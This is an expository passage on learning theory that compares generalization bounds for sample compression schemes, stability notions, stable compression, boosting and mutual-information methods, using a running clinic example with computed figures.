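By the agnostic bound, the probability on the right is then at most δ, which is what the definition requires. The paper's last chain of inequalities contains a misprint, since it bounds this probability by the expression for ε instead of δ. The misprint does not affect the theorem.

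It remains to simplify ε. Write z for √(kL/n). The condition on k says that z is at most 1/3, so the three terms of ε are

$$\frac kn=\frac{z^2}{L}\le\frac{z}{3L},\qquad \sqrt{\frac{4kL}{n}}=2z,\qquad \frac{8kL}{n}=8z^2\le\frac{8z}{3}.$$

The condition also implies that n is at least 40, so L is greater than 4. The sum is therefore less than 5z, and the constant 11 in the theorem is more than twice as large as necessary. The proof works with any agnostic bound, so a sharper one gives a smaller ε.

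If the scheme also sends side information, Ligett and Shenfeld add the number of bits to k. This is correct but looser than necessary, because a bit needs to add only ln 2, or 0.69, to the selection term. Counting a bit in k adds as much as a whole element, which is 14.5 in the theorem's formula at n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, about 21 times as much as the bit requires. For schemes that send many bits, such as the one for unions of rectangles, it is better to keep the bits and k in separate terms.

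The proof uses independence in the agnostic bound, which treats the unkept elements as fresh test data. If every patient appeared in the data ten times, the unkept elements would include nine copies of each kept one. If the data were n copies of a single record, keeping one element would reveal them all, and the loss would be close to 1. *Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations* notes a large literature on learning from dependent data when the questions are fixed in advance, but its authors know of no way to transfer it to adaptive questions.

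For the same reason, the clinic that fits ten rectangles in turn has to apply the theorem once, with k = 40, rather than to each rectangle separately.

### Releasing one random record

Ligett and Shenfeld also compare their condition with a stricter one, *local max-information*. Let X be a randomly chosen sample element, Y the output and X′ a new record that is independent of Y. Local max-information with parameters ε and δ′ requires, for every set B of record–output pairs,

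$$\Pr[(X,Y)\in B]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[(X',Y)\in B]+\delta',$$

and the same with the two probabilities exchanged. Ordinary max-information makes the corresponding comparison for the whole sample. Parity separates the two conditions.

Max-information, typical stability and (for independent elements) differential privacy all imply local max-information, which in turn implies local statistical stability. If δ′ ≤ ε ≤ 1/3, the outputs with a loss above e^ε − 1 + ε have a total probability of at most δ′/ε. To prove this, each of these outputs is paired with the records that it makes more likely. Local max-information limits how much more probable this set of pairs is when the record and output are drawn together than when they are drawn independently. Comparing that limit with the losses gives the bound. With ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 0.001, for example, the loss exceeds about 0.205 with probability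 at most 0.01.

The converse fails for the simplest compression scheme, which publishes one sample element chosen at random. Theorem 4.13 with k = 1 shows that this scheme is stable, and the loss can also be bounded directly. For every output, a random element of the sample is the published one with probability 1/n and is otherwise distributed like a new record, so the loss is at most 1/n.

To show that the mechanism violates local max-information, Ligett and Shenfeld assume that no value has a probability above 1/n² and let B contain the pairs in which the record equals the output. A record chosen at random from the sample equals the output with probability at least 1/n, while a new record does so with probability at most 1/n². For 10,000 patients, these bounds are one in ten thousand and one in a hundred million. With ε = 1, local max-information would require the first probability to be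 at most e/n² + δ′, which fails for δ′ = 1/(2n) once n is at least 6.

A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which published the paper, objected that such separations seemed tied to particular parameter values and that the paper lacked methods to make the notion useful. The first objection is partly right. If measurements can take any value, a new record never equals the published one, and the mechanism fails local max-information for every ε as long as δ′ is below 1/n. But with δ′ = 1/n it satisfies the condition even with ε = 0. More generally, local statistical stability with parameters ε and δ implies local max-information with first parameter 0 and slack ε + δ, because the two probabilities can differ by at most the expected loss.

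So the two notions differ on events of small probability. Local max-information with a tiny slack rules out an output that makes any one record vastly more likely, even if that record is only one of 10,000. Local statistical stability allows such an output, because one record hardly affects an average. The clinic's cut-off is the exact measurement of one patient, so local statistical stability allows it for the same reason.

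## How sample size and confidence enter the 2019 bound, and where it is loose

Ligett and Shenfeld's theorem limits what a few kept elements reveal, and the formula for b bits limits what a short output reveals. Both contain a square root over n and a logarithm of 1/δ, but at ordinary sample sizes the formula for b bits gives useful numbers and the theorem mostly does not. The figures below are calculated from the formulas, not quoted from the papers.

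### A 100-bit output

For 100 bits, 10,000 records and δ = 0.01, the stability loss is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{100\ln 2+\ln 100}{2\times 10{,}000}}=\sqrt{\frac{69.3+4.6}{20{,}000}}\approx 0.061,$$

except for rare outputs with total probability of at most 0.01. Lowering δ to one in a million raises the 4.6 to 13.8, and the bound rises only to 0.064. The proof calls an output rare if its probability is below δ/2ᵇ, so a smaller δ has the same effect as a longer output. Dividing δ by 10,000 costs as much as adding 13 bits. Halving the loss takes four times as many records, and with 40,000 the bound is 0.030.

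The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality. Moving a belief from 50% to 50% plus x takes a divergence of only about 2x², so small shifts need very little information. Suppose each record is the answer to one yes/no question with even odds, and the output copies 100 of the answers. A randomly chosen record is rarely one of those 100, so the loss is at most 0.005. The loss is larger if the output instead contains a little information about every record.

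For example, suppose the clinic has a list of 2¹⁰⁰ unrelated yes/no questions, and the answer to each is yes for half of all new patients. A mechanism picks the question with the most yes answers in the sample. With so many questions, the highest proportion of yes answers is about 55.8% by chance alone. The loss is the difference from the true 50%, about 0.058. This is just under the bound of 0.061, so no general bound for b-bit outputs can be much lower.

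### A few kept elements

For one kept element at the same n and δ, Theorem 4.13 gives

$$11\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2\times 10{,}000/0.01)}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.42.$$

If 30% of new patients have a "no" label, an observer who sees the output could then believe that up to 72% of the sample has that label. The bound is 0.94 for k = 5 and exceeds 1, which makes it vacuous, from k = 6 on. The theorem's condition allows k up to 76, where the formula gives 3.65. Ligett and Shenfeld use the condition only to combine the terms of their proof into one square root, so the bound can be vacuous even when the condition holds.

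Reducing the loss bound for one kept element to 0.1 takes about 212,500 records. Halving it from the original 0.42 takes about 44,000, slightly more than four times the original number, because n also appears inside the logarithm. Confidence matters more here than for bits because the theorem multiplies ln(2n/δ) by k, the number of kept elements. Lowering δ to one in a million raises the bound for one element from 0.42 to 0.54 and makes the bound for five vacuous.

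### Constants and counting

Much of the 0.42 is rounding. With 5 as the constant, as Ligett and Shenfeld's proof allows, the bound is 0.19. Left unrounded, the terms of the proof give

$$\frac kn+\sqrt{\frac{4k\ln(2n/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{8k\ln(2n/\delta)}{n}\;=\;0.0001+0.0762+0.0116\;\approx\;0.088.$$

The textbook lemma behind these terms is also generous, because it multiplies the confidence term by k. The union bound with Hoeffding's inequality counts that term once, and using it in the same proof gives

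$$\varepsilon=\frac kn+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\binom nk+\ln(1/\delta)}{2(n-k)}}.$$

The table compares the three versions at n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01. Its last column is the limit on the loss when a mechanism releases k records chosen at random.

| k | Theorem 4.13 | Unrounded terms | Union bound with Hoeffding | k random records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.088 | 0.026 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.048 | 0.0005 |
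| 20 | vacuous | 0.57 | 0.088 | 0.002 |
| 76 | vacuous | vacuous | 0.16 | 0.0076 |

Theorem 4.13 becomes vacuous at six elements and the unrounded terms at 43, but the union bound still gives a useful limit at 76. Lowering δ to one in a million raises the union bound only slightly, from 0.048 to 0.053 for five elements.

### Harmless and harmful selections

Better constants cannot close the gap in the last column. For one random record, the limit of 1/n is about 4,000 times smaller than the theorem's figure. *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Blanc, 2023) derives a general guarantee from random selection, for questions that use a random part of the sample and return few bits.

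Using the whole sample need not do harm either. The clinic's cut-off depends on every record, yet its loss exceeds 0.0005 in fewer than one sample in a hundred. The theorem's bound is still 0.42, the same as for any other single element.

Part of the excess in this case comes from a factor that the proof drops. The textbook lemma multiplies the 4k ln(2n/δ)/n under the square root by the proportion of unkept elements that have the property. Ligett and Shenfeld replace this proportion by 1, its largest possible value. For the property "lies between 0.3 and the cut-off", the proportion is zero, so the square-root term is zero and the bound falls from 0.088 to 0.012. The realisable bound of 1986 is lower still, at 0.0014, because it was designed for rules that make no mistakes on the sample.

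A mechanism can also choose its record to be as misleading as possible. Suppose that every patient has results from a million medical tests, all independent fair coin flips, and an identification number between one and a million that refers to one of the tests. The mechanism considers only the tests that the 10,000 patients' numbers refer to, finds the one with the most positive results in the sample, and publishes the record whose number refers to it.

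For any one test, the proportion of positive results in the sample typically differs from 50% by half a percentage point. The highest of about 10,000 such proportions is nearly four times as far away, at about 51.9%. Someone who sees the published record therefore knows that a patient from the sample is more likely than a new patient to be positive on that test. The loss is about 0.019, and for general n it is of order

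$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n}}.$$

The union bound gives 0.026, only about a third higher. The ln n in the theorem therefore reflects a real increase in error in the worst case, and *A New Lower Bound for Agnostic Learning with Sample Compression Schemes* (Hanneke and Kontorovich, 2018) proves that the corresponding logarithm in agnostic learning is unavoidable. But any bound that depends only on n, k and δ has the same value for the best-matched record as for a random one.

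Even the best-matched record misleads an analyst only if they ask about one particular test. For any other test, the sample average is about as reliable as if nothing had been published. Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019) suggest in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* that this may explain why some analysts overfit less than worst-case bounds predict.

### Turning stability back into accuracy

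Stability concerns beliefs, whereas an analyst wants answers close to the true averages. Ligett and Shenfeld's 2019 conversion theorem turns stability into accuracy, but it takes many records. For answers within 0.1 of the truth with δ = 0.05, and functions between 0 and 1, the theorem requires a stability loss of 0.025 with a slack of about four in ten million. With one kept element, Theorem 4.13 guarantees these values at about 6 million records. For functions between −1 and 1, the figure is 26 million.

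The requirements are strict because the proof must keep the expected error of the worst answer from about 1/δ samples below 0.632t, where t is the permitted error. A stability loss of t/4 contributes 0.5t, because the proof doubles it, and an error of t/8 relative to the sample adds 0.125t. That leaves only about 0.007t for the two slacks, each multiplied by the number of samples.

Jung and colleagues need no repeated samples, because they compare the answers with the averages that the observer expects, as in the shorter argument that Shenfeld and Ligett gave in 2021. In Jung and colleagues' theorem the errors simply add up. Suppose the answers are within α of the sample averages except with probability β, and the observer's expected averages are within ε of the true ones except with probability δ₁. Then, for any c > 0, all answers are within

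$$\alpha+c+\varepsilon$$

of the true averages, except with probability β/c + δ₁. *Adaptive Data Analysis for Growing Data* (2024) proves a theorem of the same form for samples that grow during the analysis.

The next table applies each improvement in turn to the same task. The calculations use the theorem's best case, in which one kept element is enough to rebuild all the answers, and answers that are as close to the sample averages as the 2019 theorem requires (here 0.0125). In the rows that use the 2019 addition theorem, ε is 0.0825, and two margins of 0.0025 each make up the rest of the permitted error.

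| Bound on the loss | Conversion to accuracy | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 4.13 | Ligett and Shenfeld | 6,000,000 |
| Theorem 4.13 | Jung and colleagues | 400,000 |
| Unrounded terms | Jung and colleagues | 15,000 |
| Union bound with Hoeffding | Jung and colleagues | 1,200 |
| None (direct compression bound) | None needed | 700 |

The better conversion reduces the number of records fifteenfold, and the better bounds on the loss reduce it by a further factor of more than 300. None of these changes affects the mechanism, so 6 million is a poor estimate of how many records the clinic would need.

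### Skipping the detour

The last row uses the 1986 argument without stability. The kept element determines all the questions and answers, so it also determines which answer is farthest from the truth. The compression bound for that answer's question therefore bounds the error of every other answer.

In 2016, Cummings and colleagues proved a direct bound with essentially the same three terms as the unrounded version of Theorem 4.13, and it is again about 0.088 for one element. In the example with 100 bits, the direct gap is also 0.061. Going from compression to stability therefore loosens the bound very little. The looseness comes from rounding the result to a single term and from converting stability back into accuracy.

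Stability and the direct bound both let an analyst ask any later question about an average, so asking such questions does not require stability. A bound on the rebuilt rule alone does not allow this.

Stability adds a guarantee that covers every question at once. If an output has a loss of 0.02, it shifts the observer's expected average by at most 0.02 for every function with values between 0 and 1. The direct bound covers one question at a time, and extending it to 1,000 questions chosen after seeing the cut-off raises the gap from 0.027 to 0.033. Stability also applies to mechanisms that do not compress, such as those that add noise to averages, so the same conversion theorem works for both kinds.

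The ln n can sometimes be avoided when estimating only the error of the rebuilt rule. *Learning by Compression* (2026) proves that, for stable compression schemes, the margin in the estimate of a rule's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for any k. This is the same rate as for estimating the probability of an event fixed in advance.

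## Schemes that ignore discarded elements, 2020 to 2026

The general bounds for compression schemes contain a selection term, ln(n choose k), because the scheme picks its k elements after seeing the whole sample. This term is at most k ln(n/k) + k, which gives the bounds a factor of order ln(n/k). The logarithmic factor is unavoidable for some schemes but unnecessary for many useful ones.

### A scheme that needs the logarithm

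Suppose that no patient is ill and that each record carries a measurement, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and a random identification number from 1 to 880. The mechanism divides the range of measurements into 880 equal intervals, numbered from 1 to 880. With 10,000 records, an interval contains about eleven measurements on average, but in about one sample in a hundred at least one interval is empty. The mechanism then finds the lowest-numbered empty interval and keeps one record whose identification number equals the interval's number. The reconstruction function predicts yes inside that interval and no everywhere else. If no interval is empty, the mechanism keeps nothing and the reconstruction function predicts no for everyone.

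The rule always fits the sample, because no record lies in the interval where it predicts yes. Its true error is 1/880, or 0.0011. For k = 1 and δ = 0.01, the realisable bound is 0.0014, about a fifth higher. For general n, some interval of length about (ln n)/n is empty with appreciable probability, so the error is of order (ln n)/n. This agrees with Floyd and Warmuth's finding that the logarithm cannot be removed in general.

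Hanneke and Kontorovich settled the agnostic case in 2018. For schemes of size k, the worst-case excess over the best achievable error is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ln(n/k)}{n}},$$

whereas for classes of VC dimension k it is of order √(k/n). If the reconstruction function also uses the order of the kept elements, ln(n/k) becomes ln n. For a scheme that keeps 1,000 of 10,000 records, this doubles the rate.

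### Stable schemes

In the example, the discarded records determine which interval is empty. If someone deletes the records in the first interval, the mechanism will normally choose that interval instead. A *stable compression scheme* rules this out. Write κ(S) for the elements that the scheme keeps from the sample S, and ρ for the reconstruction function. The scheme is stable if

$$\rho(\kappa(S'))=\rho(\kappa(S))\quad\text{whenever}\quad \kappa(S)\subseteq S'\subseteq S.$$

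The rectangle is stable because deleting a record from its interior does not move its edges. Deleting a kept record can still change many predictions, so a stable scheme need not be uniformly stable or differentially private.

Zhivotovskiy (2017), in *Optimal learning via local entropies and sample compression*, traces the idea to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. In 1974, twelve years before Littlestone and Warmuth's paper, they implicitly used both compression and stability to bound the expected error of the support vector machine. The argument takes a few lines. Draw n + 1 records, set one aside at random and learn from the other n. Suppose the scheme, applied to all n + 1 records, would have discarded the one set aside. By stability the rule is then the same with or without that record, and it labels all n + 1 correctly. A mistake on the record set aside therefore requires it to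 be one of the k that the scheme would have kept, so

$$\text{expected true error}\;\le\;\frac{k}{n+1}.$$

For the rectangle this is 0.0004, but that is an average over samples, and the clinic has only one. Markov's inequality gives a guarantee for a single sample by dividing the average by δ. At δ = 0.05 the result is 0.008, which is worse than the 1986 figure of 0.0037. Zhivotovskiy improved the dependence on δ, giving an error of order k ln(1/δ)/n. He also obtained the best possible form, of order (k + ln(1/δ))/n, for schemes in which deleting one kept element never causes the scheme to drop the others.

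### Counting blocks instead of elements

*Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) proved a bound of the best possible form for every stable scheme. For the rectangle, the proof starts by dividing the 10,000 records into eight blocks of 1,250. The four kept records lie in at most four blocks, so some group of four blocks contains them all. By stability, running the scheme on that group alone gives the same rectangle. The 5,000 records in the other blocks were not used to build it, so they are a fresh test. There are 70 ways to choose four blocks out of eight, so the union bound covers 70 rules instead of about 4 × 10¹⁴.

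In general there are 2k blocks and fewer than 4ᵏ groups of k blocks, and each group leaves more than (n − 2k)/2 records for testing. If n is greater than 2k and the rebuilt rule fits the whole sample, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$\text{true error}\;\le\;\frac{2}{n-2k}\Big(k\ln 4+\ln\frac1\delta\Big).$$

For the rectangle at δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.0017, less than half the general bound and about the same as the 0.0018 from the direct argument for rectangles. Using the exact count of 70 instead of 4⁴ = 256 lowers it to 0.0014.

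The factor of 2 comes from testing on only half the sample, and it can outweigh the gain. For the one-record cut-off and δ = one in a million, the block bound is 0.0030 and the 1986 bound is 0.0023. The block bound is also worse for schemes that keep a large part of the sample, because it becomes vacuous once k exceeds about 21% of n, compared with 35% for the 1986 bound.

### Imperfect fits and support vector machines

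Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, extended the block argument to rules that make mistakes on the sample. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap between the true error and the error on the unused blocks. Assigning records to blocks at random then keeps the error on the unused blocks close to the error on the whole sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two steps give

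$$|\text{true error}-\text{sample error}|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{4}{n-2k}\Big(k\ln4+\ln\frac4\delta\Big)}.$$

The new bound has no logarithm of n, but at ordinary sample sizes the constants matter more. For the rectangle with 10,000 records, the allowance is 0.063, compared with 0.043 from the union bound over all selections. The new bound is better only beyond about 400 million records. Hanneke and Kontorovich also prove a version whose main term shrinks with the sample error, so the bound for a rule with few mistakes is close to the realisable one. Another version allows the data to determine k, but adds ln((k + 1)(k + 2)) to the confidence term.

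Bousquet and colleagues used the realisable bound to answer a question that Vapnik and Chervonenkis had raised in 1974. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had shown that the support vector machine has the best possible expected error, and they essentially asked whether it also has the best possible error with high probability. The compression scheme uses their notion of an *essential support vector*, an element whose deletion changes the separating plane. In d dimensions there are at most d + 1 of these, so any larger sample contains an element that can be deleted without changing the plane. The scheme deletes such elements one at a time until at most d + 1 remain. It is stable, so the error is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/n.

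The number of essential support vectors is also at most s = (r/γ)², where r is the distance from the origin to the farthest sample element and γ is the margin. Hanneke and Kontorovich used this to prove that, if s is less than n/2,

$$\text{true error}\;\le\;\frac{2}{n-2s}\Big(s\ln4+2\ln(s+2)+\ln\frac1\delta\Big).$$

When r is five times γ, s is 25, and at n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 the bound is 0.0089. The older argument gave a bound of 0.024 for the perceptron on the same data. The new bound holds in any number of dimensions, and no learning algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

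### The probability that the kept set changes

Campi and Garatti study the kept elements on their own, without a reconstruction function. Their central quantity is the *probability of change of compression*. Add one new element z to the kept ones, run the scheme again, and see whether it still keeps the same elements:

$$\varphi(S)=\Pr\big[\kappa(\kappa(S)\cup\{z\})\ne\kappa(S)\;\big|\;S\big].$$

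This directly measures the influence of a single new element. For the rectangle, a new patient changes the kept set only if the patient is ill and lies outside the rectangle, which is exactly when the rule makes a mistake. For any scheme that always fits the data it compresses, a new element z that the rule mislabels must change the kept set, because an unchanged set would rebuild the same rule and still mislabel z. The true error is therefore at most φ. If the rule makes mistakes on the sample, one can add the mislabelled elements to the kept set. The number k then counts both kinds of element, and the enlarged scheme is still stable.

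Campi and Garatti call stability *preference* and define it by the kept set: κ(S′) = κ(S) whenever κ(S) ⊆ S′ ⊆ S. Equivalently, a subset of the data that the scheme does not choose cannot become its choice when an element is added. They avoid the word "stability" because it suggests that a small change in the input can cause only a small change in the output. Support vector machines have this property, and the Pick-to-Learn method can give it to other learning algorithms.

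The probability of change also limits the stability loss, by a short derivation. Suppose that elements which the scheme would discard one at a time are also ones it would discard together, as with the rectangle, the cut-off and the memorising rule. Once an observer has seen the kept elements, all they learn about the other n − k is that none of them would change the kept set. Each is an independent draw from the records with that property, which have total probability 1 − φ. The observer's belief about a randomly chosen sample element therefore puts weight k/n on the kept elements and spreads the rest over those records. Comparing this with the original distribution gives

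$$\ell\;\le\;\max\Big(\frac kn,\;\varphi\Big).$$

Both terms are about 0.30 for the memorising rule. For the cut-off rule, the first is 1/n and the second is the length of the interval where the rule errs.

### From the observed size to a bound

How φ varies from sample to sample depends on the unknown distribution, so a bound on φ alone that holds for every distribution would not be very informative. Campi and Garatti instead bound φ jointly with k, the number of elements kept. They set a limit ε_k for each possible k so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, φ is at most ε_k for the observed k. The clinic runs the scheme, counts the kept elements and looks up the limit, so it doesn't have to know k in advance.

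Their proof solves an optimisation problem in infinitely many dimensions. *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* (Paccagnan and Tirlea, 2026) replaces that proof with a counting argument. Let p(k, m) be the probability that the scheme, applied to the first m records, keeps exactly the first k and that φ exceeds ε_k. The new proof needs only two facts.

- The records are interchangeable, so the probability of keeping any k of the m records with φ above ε_k is "m choose k" times p(k, m). Summing over k gives the probability of a failure at sample size m, which is at most 1.
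- When another record arrives, the kept set can stay the same only if that record does not change it, which has probability at most 1 − φ. So p(k, m + 1) is at most (1 − ε_k) p(k, m).

The second fact bounds p(k, n) in terms of p(k, m) for any smaller sample size m. Paccagnan and Tirlea take a weighted average of these bounds over all m from k to n − 1, choosing the weights so that p(k, m) ends up multiplied by δ/n times "m choose k". By the first fact, each sample size then contributes at most δ/n to the failure probability, and the n sizes together contribute at most δ. The weights add up to 1 only if ε_k solves

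$$\binom nk(1-\varepsilon)^{n-k}=\frac\delta n\sum_{m=k}^{n-1}\binom mk(1-\varepsilon)^{m-k}.$$

Multiplying both sides by nε^(k+1) gives a form that is easier to compute. If B is the number of successes in n independent trials with success probability ε, then

$$n\varepsilon\,\Pr[B=k]=\delta\,\Pr[B>k].$$

The table compares the bounds for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. The third column gives the value that each rule's true error exceeds in one sample in twenty, except for the memorising rule, whose true error is always 0.30.

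| Rule | k | True error | 1986 bound | 2020 bound | 2023 bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 | 0.0009 | 0.0007 |
| Rectangle | 4 | 0.0008 | 0.0037 | 0.0017 | 0.0012 |
| Memorising rule | about 3,000 | 0.30 | 0.87 | vacuous | 0.32 |

A kept element counts in the 2023 bound much like a mistake. A rule fixed in advance that made four mistakes on 10,000 records would have an exact binomial bound of 0.0009, not far below the rectangle's 0.0012. Support vector machines benefit most because they often keep a large fraction of the sample. With 200 support vectors among 500 examples and no other mistakes, the 2023 bound is 0.47, while the 1986 and 2020 bounds are vacuous.

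The gain in stability loss is even larger. For the rectangle, the loss is at most 0.0012 with probability at least 0.95, compared with 0.043 from the union bound with Hoeffding's inequality and 0.79 from Ligett and Shenfeld's theorem. So a later question about the same records is nearly as safe as one fixed in advance, because the 9,996 discarded records behave like fresh draws from almost the original distribution.

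### How close to k/n a bound can be

Paccagnan and Tirlea also prove that, if preference is the only assumption, the limit for one size of kept set cannot be lowered without raising the limit for another. Their example uses n numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and a tiny positive number η. The scheme goes through the numbers in increasing order, keeps the smallest if it is below ε₀ + η, the next if it is below ε₁ + η, and so on, and stops at the first number that fails its test. If it stops after k numbers, a new number changes the kept set exactly when it is below ε_k + η, so φ is just above its limit. As η shrinks, the probability of stopping early approaches δ. The example is artificial, since the scheme keeps every number in the remaining samples, which make up about 1 − δ of the total.

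A different trade-off between sizes can still be worthwhile. Campi and Garatti's limits equal k/n plus a margin of order √(ln n/n) at worst, and no closer analysis of the same limits removes the logarithm. In October 2026 *Learning by Compression* proved that other limits do. For every k, the true error is at most

$$\frac kn+\frac{\max\{1,\;2\ln(1/\delta)\}}{\sqrt n},$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. In terms of the counting proof, the new limits come from giving the whole of δ to a single smaller sample size, n − √n, instead of sharing it among all of them.

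With the clinic's 10,000 records, the new limit for the rectangle is 0.030, which is 25 times the 2023 figure, and the limit for the memorising rule is slightly higher than before. For a scheme that keeps 30% of the sample, the new limits become better than the earlier ones at roughly a billion records. An analyst who expects a scheme to keep a particular number of records can get a lower limit by choosing the smaller sample size to suit that number. Setting this size to 9,626 lowers the memorising rule's limit from 0.316 to 0.311, but raises the limit for rules that keep few records.

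No valid limit can go below k/n when δ is under one half. The sample error can be far below k/n. In an extreme case from *Learning by Compression*, a mechanism draws the smallest convex region around its sample points and predicts that new points will fall inside it, so the sample error is always zero. If the points come from the edge of a circle, every sample point is a corner of the region and almost every new point falls outside it, so the true error and k/n are both 1.

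### Random subsamples and boosting

Boosting can combine rules from a *weak learner*, an algorithm that only has to beat guessing by a fixed amount γ, so that its error is at most ½ − γ under any weighting of the sample. Standard boosting gives the weak learner the whole weighted sample in each round, so rebuilding a single rule may take every element, in which case there is no useful compression.

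da Cunha, Larsen and Ritzert (2024), in *Boosting, Voting Classifiers and Randomized Sample Compression Schemes*, draw a small random subsample in each round according to the current weights and give the weak learner only that. The subsamples together are enough to rebuild the final vote. Choosing suitable subsamples without randomness might take far too long, so they extended the definition of stability to schemes that make random choices. Let S′ be a part of the sample S that the scheme could have kept. A randomised scheme is stable if running it on S′ gives each possible kept set the same probability as running it on S does, given that everything it keeps from S lies in S′.

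Their boosting algorithm satisfies this because an element's weight depends only on its label and the earlier rules, apart from a scaling factor common to all elements. Restricting the draws to S′ changes only that factor. For stable randomised schemes that fit the sample with high enough probability, the true error is again of order (k + ln(1/δ))/n.

For weak rules from a class of VC dimension d, the algorithm's error is of order

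$$\frac{(d+\ln(1/\gamma))\,\ln(n/\delta)}{\gamma^4 n}.$$

The best earlier bound for a method that returns a single weighted vote was of order d ln(n/d) ln n/(γ²n), with two logarithms of the sample size instead of one. The new bound has γ⁴ in place of γ², so it is smaller only when ln(n/d) exceeds about 1/γ². Ignoring constants, this means n must exceed about 500d if the weak learner errs 10% of the time. If it errs 40% of the time, ln(n/d) must exceed 100, and no data set is that large. The theorem guarantees the smaller of the two bounds, so its guarantee is at most a constant factor worse than the earlier one. The remaining logarithm arises because the number of rounds, and with it the number of kept elements, grows with ln n. In 2022 Larsen and Ritzert had removed both logarithms with a more complicated method, which takes a majority vote of majority votes.

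## Measuring information and subsampling instead of counting bits, 2016 to 2026

The bounds so far depend on how many outputs a mechanism could return or how many sets of elements a scheme could keep, regardless of how often each occurs. If a mechanism with 1,024 possible outputs returns the same one on almost every sample, its output reveals far less than ten bits about the data. *Mutual information* measures how much an output reveals on average.

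### Mutual information

When an observer who knows the distribution sees an output y, the probability of a particular sample s changes from Pr[S = s] to Pr[S = s | Y = y]. The mutual information between sample and output is the average logarithm of the ratio,

$$I(S;Y)=\mathbb E\left[\log_2\frac{\Pr[S\mid Y]}{\Pr[S]}\right]\ \text{bits}.$$

Max-information is the largest value of the same logarithm. A b-bit output has at most b bits of mutual information with the sample, and less if some outputs are more common than others. If the clinic's mechanism chooses among 1,024 cut-offs, a 10-bit output, but returns the same one for 99% of samples, its mutual information is at most about 0.18 bits.

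Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, used this quantity to limit the bias of data exploration, and Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, applied it to learning. If an analyst uses the output to choose a function with values between 0 and 1, the expected generalisation gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{I(S;Y)\,\ln 2}{2n}}.$$

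This follows from the derivation for b-bit outputs in the section on local statistical stability, because averaging the divergence used there over all outputs gives the mutual information. With 10,000 records, the bound is 0.0025 for the mechanism that nearly always returns the same cut-off and 0.019 for a full ten bits.

The information revealed about the data adds up over the steps of an adaptive analysis, so Russo and Zou suggest that the analyst set a budget in advance, based on the sample size and the bias they can tolerate, and stop when it runs out. Keeping the expected gap within 0.02 on 10,000 records allows 11.5 bits. The mutual information depends on the unknown distribution, so the analyst has to work with an upper bound. For a differentially private mechanism with parameter ε and δ = 0, one such bound is ε²n/2 nats. Publishing an error rate on these records with Laplace noise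 of typical size 0.01 therefore uses at most 0.72 bits, and the budget covers sixteen such releases.

### Averages and rare failures

A small average can hide a rare disaster. Dwork and colleagues gave this as their reason for using max-information. Let β be the probability that a sample misleads the analyst about an output that does not depend on it. They remark that I bits of mutual information allow the probability of being misled to rise as high as

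$$\frac{I}{2\log_2(1/\beta)}.$$

For example, suppose a mechanism has an endless list of unrelated yes/no questions, and half of all new patients would answer yes to each. With probability 12.8%, it goes down the list and publishes the first question to which at least 55% of the 10,000 sampled patients answer yes. Otherwise it publishes nothing. For a question fixed in advance, the probability β of a proportion that high is about 8 × 10⁻²⁴, so the mechanism usually has to go through some 10²³ questions to find one. That question's position in the list carries about 78 bits of information. Since the mechanism publishes a question only 12.8% of the time, its mutual information is 10 bits.

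One sample in eight therefore misleads the analyst by at least 0.05. If the output had a description length of 10 bits, the description-length theorem would limit this probability to 2¹⁰β, or about 8 × 10⁻²¹. The formula in the remark gives 6.5%, and a lemma restated in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2020) gives an upper limit of (I + 1)/log₂(1/β), here 14%. More data reduce the probability only slowly. With ten times as many records and the same 10 bits of mutual information, the probability of a gap of 0.05 can still be about 1.4%.

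### The paired sample

Mutual information can also be infinite for harmless outputs. A measurement with endless digits contains infinitely many bits, so the clinic's one-record cut-off has infinite mutual information with the sample. Steinke and Zakynthinou cite a proof that when measurements can take infinitely many values, no method that always returns a cut-off fitting the sample has a finite limit on its mutual information that holds for all distributions.

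Their remedy is to ask whether an observer could recognise the sample, not whether they could reconstruct it. Draw 2n records and arrange them in n pairs. Toss a fair coin for each pair to decide which of the two records goes into the sample, and run the mechanism on the n chosen records. The other n, called ghosts, exist only in the analysis. Now show the observer all 2n records together with the output. The *conditional mutual information* (CMI) is the information that the output Y then gives about the coins C, given the table of pairs Z:

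$$\mathrm{CMI}=I(Y;C\mid Z).$$

The CMI is at most n bits because there are n coins. A published record reveals the outcome of one coin, however many digits the record has, so releasing one random record gives a CMI of one bit.

A compression scheme of size k has a CMI of at most k log₂(2n) bits, and the proof takes three steps.

1. Fix the table of 2n records. Whatever the coins, the scheme keeps k records from this table, and the kept records determine the output. By post-processing, the output reveals no more about the coins than the choice of kept records does.
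2. There are "2n choose k" ways to choose k records from the table, which is at most (2n)ᵏ.
3. A choice among N possibilities carries at most log₂ N bits of information. Hence the CMI is at most k log₂(2n).

In their proof, Steinke and Zakynthinou number the kept records by position in the sample of n. The argument works only if the records are numbered by position in the whole table of 2n, which is what the count of "2n choose k" is based on.

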